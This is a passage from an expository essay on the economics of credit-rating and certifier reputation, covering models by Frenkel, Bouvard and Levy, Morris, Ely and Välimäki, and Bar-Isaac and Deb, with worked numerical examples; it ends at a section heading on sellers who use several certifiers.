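Owners of good assets bear much of the cost of rating inflation. In the first row of the table, they receive $93.03 instead of $95, while the owner of a bad asset with an inflated rating receives $93.03 instead of $70. Investors pay a fair price on average because they allow for some inflation. Naïve investors, who pay extra for a high rating however inaccurate it is, are important in several other models, but Jeon and Lovo attribute inflation in Frenkel's model to informed issuers.

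This answers part of the objection, since ratings can be inflated and still be useful to investors who aren't naïve. But it makes the crisis harder to explain, because investors who correctly allowed for inflated ratings would have paid less for mortgage securities and been less surprised by their losses. Double reputation can explain why agencies gave overgenerous ratings, but not, by itself, why investors paid so much. Investors may have trusted the agencies too much to begin with, used the ratings to satisfy regulators, or been unlucky.

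### Why mortgage securities and not corporate bonds

The big agencies rated corporate bonds and structured products at the same time, and issuers paid for both. The issuer-pays model therefore can't explain on its own why rating inflation would be worse in one market than in the other. Frenkel argues that the small number of issuers in structured-asset markets can explain why inflation occurred specifically in mortgage-backed securities (MBSs) and collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Both are forms of securitisation, and a CDO pools debts from different borrowers, often including MBSs.

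Jeon and Lovo report that roughly 60% of structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. This gap doesn't prove that the ratings were inflated, because banks designed the senior tranches to get AAA ratings.

The two markets also differ in how much business an agency can win by being lenient. *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) describes a "two-rating norm" for American corporate bonds, under which an issuer needs ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's to reach a broad range of investors. If the issuer has to hire both agencies anyway, neither gains much by being known as lenient. The paper finds favours to issuers harder to explain in corporate bonds than in structured finance. This fits Frenkel's mechanism, since a private reputation is valuable only if the client can take its business elsewhere.

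Most structured products had more than one rating too. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found that two or three agencies rated more than 80% of the tranches they studied. But a bank that wants two ratings and can choose from three agencies can still leave out the strictest, so competition for its business could reward leniency.

Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, offers an explanation that doesn't rely on private reputation. He argues that agencies reduced the information gap between issuers and investors in the bond market but not in structured finance, because ratings there were harder to verify. If outsiders can't tell whether a rating was right, they can't punish an agency for getting it wrong. Both this explanation and Frenkel's could be true, since poor verification also makes it easier to keep a double reputation.

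Comparing issuers within the structured market would help to separate the two explanations. If difficulty of verification were the only cause, a bank that brings in many deals should get no better treatment than a bank with similar products that brings in few. Frenkel's model implies that the agency has more reason to favour the frequent client. Jeon and Lovo cite as support for Frenkel a study in which agencies gave better ratings to large banks and to banks likely to bring them more securities business. But the same pattern could arise if managers gave in to important clients without trying to build a reputation for leniency.

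The ratings may also have been mistakes. Benmelech and Dlugosz give anecdotal evidence that one of the main causes of the disaster was overreliance on statistical models that didn't account for many borrowers defaulting together in a downturn. Suppose a senior tranche loses money only if two loans both default, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. The chance of a loss is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the loans always default together. An agency that wrongly assumes independence will rate the tranche far too highly, even if it isn't trying to please anyone.

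This matters for Frenkel's explanation because the issuer must be able to tell that its rating is too high. If a bank believed the same faulty model as the agency, it would have thought its AAA rating was deserved and learned nothing about the agency's leniency. Double reputation can therefore explain inflated ratings only where banks knew, or at least suspected, that their products were worse than their ratings suggested. Poor models and private reputation could both have inflated ratings, since an agency that wants to please its clients has less reason to look for flaws in a generous model.

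### Taking away the reward for leniency

The mechanism depends on the issuer being able to return to an agency that treated it well. Jeon and Lovo therefore suggest breaking the link between an agency's reputation and its ability to attract issuers, and they discuss two ways to do this.

One option is to require issuers to change agencies regularly, as some rules require companies to do with their auditors. An issuer that has received an inflated rating would then have to leave the agency, but it could return later. If three agencies took turns of three years each, the issuer would be back after six years. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a dollar of business then is worth about 53 cents today, so rotation would roughly halve the value of the reward for leniency. Rotation would also make each new agency spend time learning about the issuer.

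A stronger measure is to have a central body match issuers with agencies. Issuers would still pay for their ratings, but their private opinions of agencies would no longer decide who got the work. The Dodd–Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study this idea for structured products, and to adopt a system in which a board would choose the agency for each initial rating unless it found a better system. According to Sangiorgi and Spatt, the Franken Amendment, which proposed the board, had the support of almost two-thirds of the 99 senators who voted on it. The Commission published its study in 2012.

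The results would depend on how the board chose agencies. Jeon and Lovo say that its criteria should encourage accuracy and give new agencies a chance to build a reputation. If the board considered issuers' satisfaction, it would restore the reward for leniency. Issuers could also buy extra ratings from agencies they chose themselves. Private reputation would still help an agency win that work, so central assignment would protect investors only to the extent that they relied on the rating from the agency the board assigned.

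## The case that reputation can pull either way: Bouvard and Levy's model

In Frenkel's model, an agency has two reputations because issuers know things that investors don't. Bouvard and Levy show that a certifier can have a reason to be lenient even when it has only one reputation. In their model, buyers and sellers have the same evidence about the certifier's accuracy, and the certifier knows no more than they do.

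The conflict is between two groups of potential clients. Sellers with good products want the most accurate certifier because they have nothing to hide, while sellers with bad products want one that might miss the flaws. The certifier collects fees from both groups, so its reputation for accuracy attracts some clients and can put off others. Buyers determine the price of a certified product, but because they compete with each other, they pay its average value and break even however accurate the certifier is.

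### Who applies for certification

Each period of the model works like this:

1. A seller learns whether its product is good or bad, then decides whether to apply for certification. Applying has a fixed cost, φ, which the seller pays whether the product passes or fails.
2. The certifier tests the product. Good products always pass, while bad ones pass with probability q. A more accurate certifier has a lower q.
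3. Buyers see the result and bid for the product.

The cost φ includes the certifier's fee and other expenses, such as packaging a financial product for investors. With only one certifier, the split between the fee and other expenses doesn't affect the results, so the example below treats the whole cost as a fee.

In Bouvard and Levy's model, sellers pay the same fee whether they pass or fail, so the certifier gains nothing today from a lenient verdict. In the model by Mathis and colleagues, the agency is tempted to lie to collect today's fee, and concern for its reputation restrains it. Bouvard and Levy remove that temptation so that any leniency must come from the certifier's concern for its reputation.

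Buyers won't pay anything for an uncertified product in this model. A bad seller therefore applies if its chance of passing, multiplied by the price P of a certified product, is at least the cost of applying. If qP is greater than φ, more bad sellers apply, and the price falls because more bad products pass. This continues until qP = φ, so the price settles at

P = φ/q.

A good seller is certain to pass, so it applies for certification if the price minus the cost is at least the value it gets from keeping the product.

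Suppose again that 40 of 100 sellers have good products, and that the value they get from keeping them is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applying costs 0.2. If the certifier catches 60% of bad products, a bad product has a 40% chance of passing, so the price must be 0.5 for bad sellers to break even. Good sellers get 0.3 after paying the cost, so the 12 who value their products at 0.3 or less apply. Buyers will pay 0.5 only if half of the certified products are good, so 12 bad products must also pass, which means 30 bad sellers apply. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

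| Share of bad products caught | Price of a certified product | Good sellers who apply | Bad sellers who apply | Total applicants | Fees collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.33 | 5 | 18 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 12 | 30 | 42 | 8.4 |
| 67% | 0.60 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 9.6 |
| 71% | 0.70 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 10.0 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 9.6 |

### Why profit rises and then falls

Greater accuracy always attracts good sellers, because it raises the price of a certified product without reducing their chance of passing. It both attracts and deters bad sellers, because they get a higher price if they pass but are less likely to pass.

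When the certifier is inaccurate, the higher price matters more to bad sellers. They gain from being mistaken for good sellers, and they gain little if few good sellers apply. In the example, the number of bad applicants grows until the certifier catches about 67% of bad products, then falls. At first the certifier gains more good applicants than it loses bad ones, but when accuracy rises from 71% to 75%, it gains four good applicants and loses six bad ones, so its income drops.

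Bouvard and Levy's Proposition 1 generalizes this result. The certifier's profit rises with its reputation for accuracy up to a point, then falls.

The level of accuracy that is best for the certifier isn't best for the market. Selling a good product creates value whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, while selling a bad one creates none. As accuracy rises from 71% to 75% in the example, more good products are sold and the total gain from trade grows from 15 to 16.8. But the certifier's income falls from 10 to 9.6, so it would prefer the less accurate test.

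### When a certifier blunts its own test

Proposition 1 describes what the certifier would like people to believe. Bouvard and Levy then use a two-period model to study how the certifier acts on that preference. The certifier's reputation is the probability that it has the more precise of two possible technologies. In the first period, it can secretly improve its test by making extra checks, or secretly weaken it.

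Both are costly. Weakening a test may involve destroying or falsifying information, and could lead to lawsuits or penalties. The certifier can't change the result once the test has produced it. Bouvard and Levy cite reports that rating agencies adjusted their models, or the models' inputs, rather than directly changing the final ratings.

After the first period, everyone learns whether the product was good. Only a bad product changes the certifier's reputation, which rises if the certifier caught it and falls if the certifier passed it.

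Suppose the better technology catches 78% of bad products and the worse one 60%, with the same sellers and costs as before. The table shows how the result of testing one bad product affects the number of applicants in the next period if everyone expects the certifier to leave its test unchanged.

| Reputation before the test | Reputation and next applicants if it catches the bad product | Reputation and next applicants if it passes the bad product |
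|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25, with 46.2 applicants | 0.12, with 44.1 applicants |
| 0.90 | 0.92, with 45.3 applicants | 0.83, with 48.0 applicants |

With a reputation of 0.2, the certifier gets more business after catching a bad product, so it works harder than it would if it didn't care about the future. With a reputation of 0.9, it gets more business after missing one, so it deliberately makes its test worse. In this example, the switch happens at a reputation of about 0.67.

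The certifier chooses its effort e by weighing the cost of changing the test against the effect on next period's profit. With a cost of ce²/2, where c measures how expensive such changes are, its best choice satisfies

c × e = μ × (profit after a catch − profit after a miss),

where μ is the chance that the applicant's product is bad. If a miss leads to a higher profit than a catch, e is negative and the certifier blunts its test. If c is high, it makes only a small change.

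In Proposition 2, the certifier's effort is positive below a certain reputation and negative above it. At that reputation the two incentives cancel out, and the certifier does not alter its test. The same is true when its reputation is 0 or 1, because nobody's belief about it can change. By contrast, in models where a better reputation is always more profitable, reputation affects conduct most at intermediate levels, where people are least sure about the expert.

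Buyers and sellers know that a highly regarded certifier has a reason to weaken its test, and they allow for this when they judge its results. The certifier still has to weaken the test, because a full-strength test would catch more bad products than people expect and make the certifier look even more accurate.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 10*, describes similar reasoning in Bengt Holmström's model, in which a worker's output depends on both ability and effort. Employers allow for the effort they expect when judging ability, but the worker must still make that effort or appear less able. Unlike this worker, Bouvard and Levy's highly regarded certifier makes an effort to look worse.

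### What the result depends on

The certifier in this model can't change its fee when its reputation changes. Bouvard and Levy defend this assumption as reasonable in the short run and in heavily regulated markets, but it matters a lot. Suppose the certifier that catches 75% of bad products could raise the cost of applying from 0.2 to 0.5. Bad sellers would stay away, because a 25% chance of passing is worth at most 0.25 to them. Every certified product would then be good and would sell for 1. The 20 good sellers who value their products at 0.5 or less would apply, paying 10 in total.

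That is as much as the certifier earned at its most profitable accuracy with the fixed fee, and no flat fee could raise more in this example. A certifier free to choose its fee could earn 10 at any accuracy of 50% or more, so it would have no reason to look less accurate. Bouvard and Levy agree that the fixed fee prevents the certifier from screening out bad sellers, but they think any arrangement that let the certifier profit from bad sellers without driving away too many good ones would have similar effects.

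The underlying cause is therefore that bad sellers pay fees, and at 71% accuracy they provide 30 of the 50. If the certifier received a budget that didn't depend on how many sellers applied, it would lose nothing by discouraging the bad ones.

The result also requires that the certifier could plausibly be accurate enough to deter bad sellers. In the example, if its best possible technology caught less than 71% of bad products, the certifier would always gain from looking more accurate, so reputation would only encourage accuracy, as in earlier models. In the abstract of the 2018 published version, Bouvard and Levy write only that profit "can be" hump-shaped. The entry of a second certifier also changes the result, in a direction that depends on whether sellers can use both.

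How accurate a certifier must be to deter bad sellers depends on the cost of applying relative to the gain from passing. In the example, applying costs a fifth of a good product's value, whereas Jeon and Lovo put the fee for a bond rating at five cents per $100 borrowed at most. In the earlier illustration of Frenkel's argument, a good rating added about $5.53 to the price of a $100 asset. If an issuer gained that much from passing and lost only the fee from failing, it would apply as long as its chance of passing was above about 0.9%, so the agency could catch 99% of bad assets before its fee discouraged anyone.

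For credit ratings, then, the fee alone is unlikely to make an agency seem too accurate. Something else, such as the expense of designing a security or the damage from a public failure, would have to deter sellers of bad products. The model leaves out this damage, because a seller that fails gets the same price as one that never applied. Where failing does real harm, even a much less accurate certifier would deter these sellers, and Bouvard and Levy's argument would apply more widely.

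### Honest experts who fear looking biased

Economists had already found other cases of bad reputation, in which caring about reputation makes an expert's information worse. In two of the best-known models, an honest expert gives poor advice to avoid being mistaken for a biased one.

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who may be biased towards one decision. One of his examples is a financial adviser who may be trying to get rid of surplus stock. An honest adviser wants the investor to make the right choice, while a biased one always wants the investor to buy more. The adviser has useful but imperfect information, and the investor will consult her again about a second decision.

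Suppose that an adviser's information is right 75% of the time and that the investor initially thinks she is equally likely to be honest or biased. An honest adviser reports what she has learned, and a biased one always recommends buying. If she recommends buying and the investment does badly, the probability that she is honest falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Even if the investment does well, that probability falls to 0.43, because a biased adviser is more likely to have recommended buying. If she advises against buying, the investor concludes that she is honest, whether or not the advice was right.

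An honest adviser who thinks the investment is good therefore has a reason to advise against it, even if she doesn't care about her reputation for its own sake. She wants the investor to believe her next time, when she may have something more important to say.

Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough compared with the first, the adviser's first recommendation conveys no information. As honest advisers become more willing to say "don't buy", the investor learns less from hearing it. Saying it falsely then does less harm, so honest advisers become even more willing to say it.

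Reputation can also make a biased adviser in this model more truthful and help the investor learn whether the adviser is biased. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, reach a bleaker result, in which reputation destroys all the gains from dealing with an expert. In their example, as Wolitzky explains it, half of cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Each motorist comes once, and can see which repairs earlier motorists got but not whether they needed them.

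Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist and the wrong one costs 2. Motorists initially think the mechanic is 90% likely to be honest. If they expect an honest mechanic to do the right repairs, they will hire him as long as this probability is at least one third. Each engine he replaces halves the odds that he is honest, so four in a row reduce the probability to 36%, and a fifth would reduce it to 22%.

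Now suppose an honest mechanic who takes one customer a year has replaced four engines in a row, and the fifth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, nobody will hire him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he proves he is honest, because a bad mechanic would never do one. He does the useless tune-up if he values next year's business at more than 75% of this year's.

But the fifth motorist can work this out. Whatever the car needs, an honest mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine. Either repair is wrong half the time, so the motorist doesn't hire him. Replacing a fourth engine would now end the mechanic's business, so the same reasoning applies to the fourth motorist. It continues back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though he is probably honest.

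This argument assumes that motorists would always hire a mechanic who had proved his honesty. Without that assumption, motorists may sometimes hire him, but his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) identify two conditions behind this collapse. First, customers must be able to stay away, and when they do, later customers learn nothing more about the expert. Second, any conduct that would attract customers must also risk suggesting that the expert is bad. For example, good mechanics sometimes have to replace engines, so honest repairs can look suspicious. The collapse can be avoided if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic will do the right repair whatever the consequences for him.

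### How the three mechanisms differ

The adviser and the mechanic want to look as honest as possible, and they give bad advice because good advice could make them look biased. Bouvard and Levy's certifier is not afraid of looking biased. In an earlier version of their paper, Bouvard and Levy write that it wants to be known as what would be the "bad type" in the other models.

| | Morris's adviser | Ely and Välimäki's mechanic | Bouvard and Levy's certifier |
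|---|---|---|---|
| What others are unsure about | Whether she is biased | Whether he is biased | How accurate its technology is |
| What the expert knows about the right answer | She has useful but imperfect information | He knows it | It knows only what its test shows |
| What the expert wants others to believe | That she is honest | That he is honest | That it is moderately accurate |
| What the expert gains | Influence over later decisions | Later customers | Later applications from good and bad sellers |
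| How the information gets worse | She holds back advice that a biased adviser would give | He does tune-ups on cars that need engines | It weakens its test when its reputation is high |

These two problems have different remedies. Morris's adviser could tell the truth without hurting her reputation if she could prove afterwards what she had known. Better evidence wouldn't help with Bouvard and Levy's certifier, because everyone already learns the true quality of the products it tests. It would have no incentive to make its test less accurate if it no longer gained from attracting bad sellers.

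Repeat customers also have different effects in different models. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses in their kind of model can be avoided if all parties have long-run objectives. In Frenkel's model, rating inflation is profitable because clients return. Ely and Välimäki's motorist relies on the mechanic's judgement and suffers if it is wrong, whereas Frenkel's issuer benefits when the agency overrates its product. A lasting relationship with an expert can therefore protect the person who uses the advice, but it can corrupt the advice when the relationship is with the party being judged.

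## When the client's opinion outweighs the outsiders'

On the reputational-capital view, outsiders may find out about a false verdict and stop trusting the certifier. In Frenkel's model, the client finds out immediately that the verdict is false and may come back because of it. Both can happen to the same certifier, so the overall effect depends on which is larger.

A simple condition compares them. It is only a summary of the arguments so far, and not a theorem from any of the papers. Suppose that the certifier gets the same fee whatever its verdict. Let r be the chance that the same client returns with another product, and B the value of that client's goodwill if it does. Let p be the chance that outsiders detect the false verdict, and L the certifier's loss if they do. Leniency pays when

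r × B > p × L.

Suppose B is 10 and L is 40, and each of N clients is equally likely to bring the next product, so r is 1/N. If outsiders detect 5% of false verdicts, the expected loss is 2 and the expected gain is 10/N, so leniency leaves the certifier better off if it has fewer than five clients. If they detect 20%, the expected loss is 8, and leniency leaves the certifier better off only if it has a single client.

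If no client ever returns, r is zero and the certifier has no reason to be lenient, as the reputational-capital view predicts. In Frenkel's markets with few issuers, r is large. Bouvard and Levy's highly regarded certifier, however, attracts more applicants when it looks less accurate. Its L is therefore negative, so leniency can be profitable even if no client returns.

The condition slightly overstates the gain from leniency. Clients have no use for a certifier that nobody believes, so exposure can destroy their goodwill too. If the certifier keeps B only when its lie stays hidden, the gain with four clients and a 5% chance of detection falls from 2.5 to about 2.4, still above the expected loss of 2. With a single client and a 20% chance of detection, the gain falls from 10 to 8, which only equals the expected loss, so even this certifier gains nothing overall from leniency.

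### Failures that are rare and catastrophic

Some products almost never fail, but do enormous damage when they do. Suppose outsiders discover only 0.5% of false verdicts, but the certifier loses 400 each time they do. The expected loss is again 2, so the certifier still gains from leniency if it has fewer than five clients.

A certifier can't lose more than it has. If its assets and future business are worth 40 in total, it loses 40 whether the failure costs other people 400 or 400,000. The expected loss is then only 0.2, and leniency is profitable with fewer than 50 clients.

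| Case | Chance of detection | Certifier's loss | Expected loss | When leniency pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 5% | 40 | 2 | Fewer than 5 clients |
| Failures that are easier to detect | 20% | 40 | 8 | Only 1 client |
| Rare catastrophes, with no limit on the loss | 0.5% | 400 | 2 | Fewer than 5 clients |
| Rare catastrophes, with the loss limited to 40 | 0.5% | 40 | 0.2 | Fewer than 50 clients |

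The last row assumes that a certifier with 49 clients has no more to lose than one with five, but DeAngelo's argument implies that it would have more. If each client adds 8 to the business at risk, the certifier has 40 at stake with five clients and 400 with 50. Leniency is then profitable with up to 15 clients, fewer than in the last row but still nearly four times as many as when the loss has no limit.

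Detecting false verdicts before anything goes wrong would help more. If an inspector re-examined one verdict in 20 at random and always recognised a false one, the chance of detection would be at least 5%. Leniency would again be worthwhile only with fewer than five clients, even if the loss were limited to 40. The inspector would need to see the evidence behind the verdict, because the product itself would seldom show a problem.

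### Which clients return and what they tell each other

Clients are rarely all the same size. If one client brings 40% of the products and 60 others bring 1% each, the chance that a product's client also brings the next one is about 17%, averaged over all products. With an expected loss of 2, leniency is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20%, so this certifier seems to have no reason to be lenient.

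But the certifier can treat its clients differently. The large client's goodwill is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, while a small client's is worth 0.1, so leniency is worthwhile only with the large client. The certifier would be strict with the other 60, which would help preserve its public reputation. A regulator who looked only at the number of clients, or at the average verdict, could easily miss the favouritism.

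Clients may also talk to each other. A certifier with 100 equal clients normally gains almost nothing by favouring one of them. But if each of the others has a 25% chance of hearing about it, there is about a 26% chance that the next client knows. r is then best understood as the chance that the next client knows of the leniency, not just the chance that the same client returns. The expected gain is 2.6, so leniency is worthwhile.

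Talk also makes exposure more likely. About 26 clients now know that the certifier is lenient. If each has just a 1% chance of telling outsiders, the overall chance of detection rises from 5% to about 27%. The expected loss is then nearly 11, more than the goodwill would be worth even if the next client were certain to know. A client that received a favour has good reason to keep quiet, but one that only heard about it may not, especially if its own product is good and inflated verdicts on other products lower its price.

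### What a failure tells outsiders

A failure is less damaging if outsiders can blame it on bad luck. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, study people who have private information about an asset and can profit by making misleading announcements. Even an honest person's information is sometimes wrong, so a false announcement doesn't prove that the speaker lied. They find that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being sure that he is doing so.

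Suppose investors think a speaker is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic. They expect an honest speaker's forecasts to be right 80% of the time and an opportunist's 50% of the time. One wrong forecast lowers the probability that the speaker is honest from 0.5 to 0.29, but two correct ones bring it back to 0.51. An opportunist can therefore lie, rebuild trust by telling the truth, and lie again. If honest speakers were never wrong, one false forecast would permanently end the speaker's credibility.

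This kind of recovery reduces L for a certifier. If the certifier loses only 10 after a failure, a quarter of the 40, before trust returns, the expected loss at a 5% chance of detection is 0.5, and leniency is profitable with fewer than 20 clients.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary when it is hard to verify whether they are truthful. Such restrictions remove the profit from lying instead of relying on the public to catch liars. A certifier profits from its clients, not from its own trades, so the closest equivalent would be to stop clients from rewarding leniency, as central assignment of rating agencies would do.

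Bar-Isaac and Shapiro find that accuracy falls more during booms when conditions tend to return to normal than when they persist. This may be because, if a boom is about to end, an agency that loses its reputation gives up less future business, so L is small compared with what it can earn today.

Regulation can also reduce L by guaranteeing some of the demand for ratings. If rules protect half of the business, L falls from 40 to 20. At a 5% chance of detection, leniency is then profitable for a certifier with fewer than ten clients, rather than fewer than five.

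Rules can also make a lenient verdict more valuable to the client. Josephson and Shapiro (2015), in *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance*, model an agency that both designs and rates securities. Some investors can buy only securities above a minimum quality. Ratings are more inflated when that minimum is higher, and less inflated when the underlying assets are better. A regulator who raised the minimum to protect investors would also increase what the seller of a substandard security gains from a generous rating.

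### Goodwill loses value when trust falls

The value of a client's goodwill depends on outsiders, because a favourable verdict is worth less when fewer people believe it. In the earlier illustration of Frenkel's argument, the amount that a good rating added to an asset's price fell by 16% after a default, and by 44% if investors were certain that the agency was opportunistic. If goodwill loses value in the same proportion, a B of 10 falls to 8.4 in the first case and 5.6 in the second. With an expected loss of 2, leniency would be profitable with up to four clients in the first case and up to two in the second.

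This does not necessarily limit leniency, because a distrusted certifier also has less business left to lose, so L falls too. If B and L both halve, so do both sides of the condition, and leniency is still worthwhile with fewer than five clients. Falling trust therefore makes a certifier more honest only if its clients' goodwill loses value faster than the business at risk. The opposite may happen where regulation guarantees demand, because clients will still want a lenient verdict to satisfy the rules, while the certifier has little trust left to protect.

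### When both audiences see everything

In the models so far, clients know more than outsiders about how the certifier behaves. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014), in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, vary what each audience sees in a model of an agent serving two audiences that want different things. Concern for reputation makes the agent better off in the long run if both audiences see everything the agent does, but worse off if they see different things.

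In the working-paper version, Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013) give the example of a manager who reports to a finance director and a marketing director. The model works like this:

1. The manager is naturally suited to either finance or marketing, and the directors don't know which.
2. In each period, the manager completes two projects. Each can be a finance project, a marketing project or a compromise.
3. A project that suits the manager costs the manager nothing. A compromise costs c, and a project of the opposite kind costs C, which is at least as much.
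4. A finance project is worth 1 to the finance director and nothing to the marketing director, and the reverse is true of a marketing project. A compromise is worth m to each of them.
5. Each director pays the manager what he or she expects both projects to be worth.

With separate observation, the finance director sees only the first project and the marketing director sees only the second, although each cares about both projects. With common observation, each director sees both.

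A manager who didn't care about reputation would always do the projects that cost nothing. On average, the two directors together would pay 2 per period. Suppose m is 0.8, c is 0.3, C is 0.6 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The table shows the manager's options, leaving out strategies that involve chance.

| What the manager does | Average earnings after costs | Possible with separate observation | Possible with common observation |
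|---|---|---|---|
| Two projects of the kind that suits him or her | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| Two compromises | 2.6 | No | Yes |
| A finance project for the finance director and a marketing project for the marketing director | 1.4 | Yes | No |

When the directors observe the manager separately, the manager caters to each of them. A manager suited to finance pays 0.6 for a marketing project to impress the marketing director. But the marketing director assumes that the manager is also doing a finance project that the director can't see, and so pays only 1 for the pair. The finance director reasons the same way and also pays 1. The manager collects 2, spends 0.6 and would have been better off if nobody had expected catering.

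Stopping would be even worse for the manager, because a marketing director who saw a finance project would pay nothing from then on, leaving only the finance director's payment of 1. The manager can therefore keep catering to both directors as long as C is no greater than δ.

The manager can't avoid this by promising to do only finance projects. If the marketing director believed that marketing managers did only marketing projects, a finance manager could do one marketing project and then collect 2 from each director in every later period. This temptation disappears only if C is at least 2δ/(1 − δ), which is 18 in this example. The manager would therefore prefer a very high C under separate observation, because nobody would then expect catering.

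With common observation, a finance manager can show both directors two finance projects. The marketing director stops paying, but the finance director pays 2, and the manager has no costs. Since 2 is more than 1.4, the manager would never keep catering.

Common observation also makes compromise possible. Each director pays 1.6 for two compromises, and the manager keeps 2.6 after costs. The manager continues to compromise if

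c ≤ δ(2m − 1),

which is 0.3 ≤ 0.54 in this example. Each director must value a compromise at more than half of what the ideal project is worth, or the right-hand side would not be positive.

With separate observation, a finance manager would replace the first compromise with a finance project. The manager loses nothing by switching and pleases the finance director, and the marketing director never sees the project. Compromise therefore breaks down. Bar-Isaac and Deb show that it can't last for ever even if managers choose at random between projects. It also breaks down under common observation if everyone knows when the relationship will end, because nobody compromises in the last period.

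If the manager can't let both directors see everything, serving only one of them may be the next best choice. A manager who knows they are suited to finance can take payment only from the finance director and earn 2 instead of 1.4. A manager who doesn't yet know should choose finance if the probability of being suited to it is above 1/(1 + C), or 62.5% here.

A certifier can't simply favor its clients over outsiders in this way, because clients pay for a verdict that outsiders believe. It could charge only outsiders, but would then face the free-rider problem.

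### When openness doesn't produce accuracy

Common observation ends catering in this model because each director cares about both projects. If each director instead paid only for his or her own project, catering to both would earn the manager 1.4, while doing two finance projects would earn 1. Bar-Isaac and Deb find that in this case catering can continue under common observation, and may even be the best outcome. Common observation would be more useful with a published rating, because leniency to the issuer directly harms investors who rely on the same grade.

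Their results are also about what benefits the agent. The directors pay what they expect to receive, so they neither gain nor lose from openness. Neither director is right or wrong to prefer finance or marketing, so a compromise between them can be best for everyone, whereas a compromise between an issuer who wants a high rating and an investor who wants a true one may just be a rating that is slightly too high.

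Bouvard and Levy's certifier makes this kind of compromise when it chooses a less accurate test to keep bad sellers' fees, even though everyone has the same evidence about its accuracy. Giving everyone the same evidence may therefore prevent a certifier from having two reputations without giving it any reason to want a reputation for the greatest accuracy.

Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014) examine this problem more generally in *What is a good reputation?* When audiences have different preferences, it isn't obvious which reputation is good, and the reward can rise and fall as a reputation increases. They use standard examples from the economics of competition and a two-period model of career concerns, in which people work harder today to affect what others think of them tomorrow.

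*Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, an earlier draft by Bar-Isaac and Deb (2012), includes an example with a seller and two customers whose tastes lie at opposite ends of a scale from −1 to 1. Each customer will pay 3 minus the square of the distance between the product's reputation and the customer's taste. Suppose the seller charges both customers the same price and the customers are certain about the product. With a reputation of 0, the seller earns 4, because each customer will pay 2. At 0.3 it earns about 2.6, and at 1 it earns 3 by selling to only one customer.

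A seller with a reputation of 0.1 therefore wants to move towards the middle, while one at 0.5 wants to move further out. Two sellers with similar products can work equally hard to push their reputations in opposite directions. The draft suggests that this could help explain how Marlboro, which Philip Morris first marketed to women, later became the cowboy's cigarette.

The draft applies the same idea to rating agencies, which can lose issuers by seeming either too lenient or too tough. The best reputation to have with everyone at once may therefore be somewhere between the two.

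Concern for reputation can also do harm for reasons unrelated to what each audience sees. In the model in *Horizontal reputation*, welfare may be lower in one equilibrium than if nobody cared about reputation. The paper presents this as a different explanation from Bar-Isaac and Deb's, which relies on audiences seeing only part of what the agent does.

Openness can even make a certifier more lenient if clients understand the new information better than outsiders do. Suppose a certifier with 100 equal clients has to publish technical details of every verdict. Outsiders struggle to interpret them, so the chance of detection rises only from 5% to 10%, but half of the clients know enough about similar products to recognise a generous verdict. The expected loss from leniency doubles from 2 to 4, while the expected gain rises from 0.1 to 5, so the certifier now benefits from being lenient. It would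 no longer benefit if the details helped outsiders detect more than one false verdict in eight.

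## Whether competition and fee rules favour clients or outsiders

A certifier gains from leniency when r × B > p × L, that is, when the client's expected goodwill is worth more than the expected loss of outsiders' trust. If there is a rival certifier, a client that dislikes a strict verdict can switch to it, so the client's goodwill matters more. But a certifier that loses outsiders' trust can also lose business to the rival, which makes their trust matter more too. The overall effect depends largely on whether each client uses one certifier or several, and on whether clients can hide verdicts they don't like.

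### When each seller uses one certifier

Bouvard and Levy add a second certifier to their two-period model. It enters in period 2 with a reputation for accuracy that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

If each seller can apply to only one certifier (singlehoming), the certifier with the better reputation gets all the applicants. Good sellers choose it because buyers pay more for its approval. Bad sellers would have a better chance of passing with the other certifier, but its approval would be worthless without good sellers, so they have to apply where the good sellers do.

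The first certifier therefore keeps its market with a probability equal to its reputation. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the better technology catches 78% of bad products and the worse one 60%.

| Reputation before testing a bad product | Next applicants, on average, if it catches the product | Next applicants, on average, if it passes the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, no rival | 46.2 | 44.1 |
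| 0.20, with a rival | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.90, no rival | 45.3 | 48.0 |
| 0.90, with a rival | 41.7 | 40.0 |

When it faces a rival, the certifier with a reputation of 0.9 no longer wants to weaken its test, because it now gains more by catching the bad product. Competition changes L from negative to positive for this certifier, and the most profitable reputation rises from about 0.63 to about 0.95.

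The general result, Proposition 3, is that a certifier that would blunt its test as a monopolist blunts it less, or not at all, when it faces a rival. The proposition doesn't cover certifiers with poor reputations, and Bouvard and Levy call the overall effect of competition unclear. A certifier that will probably lose its market has less to gain from improving. In the example, the rival strengthens the incentives of the certifier with a reputation of 0.2, but only because that certifier would have had plenty of applicants on its own and so has many to lose.

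### When sellers use several

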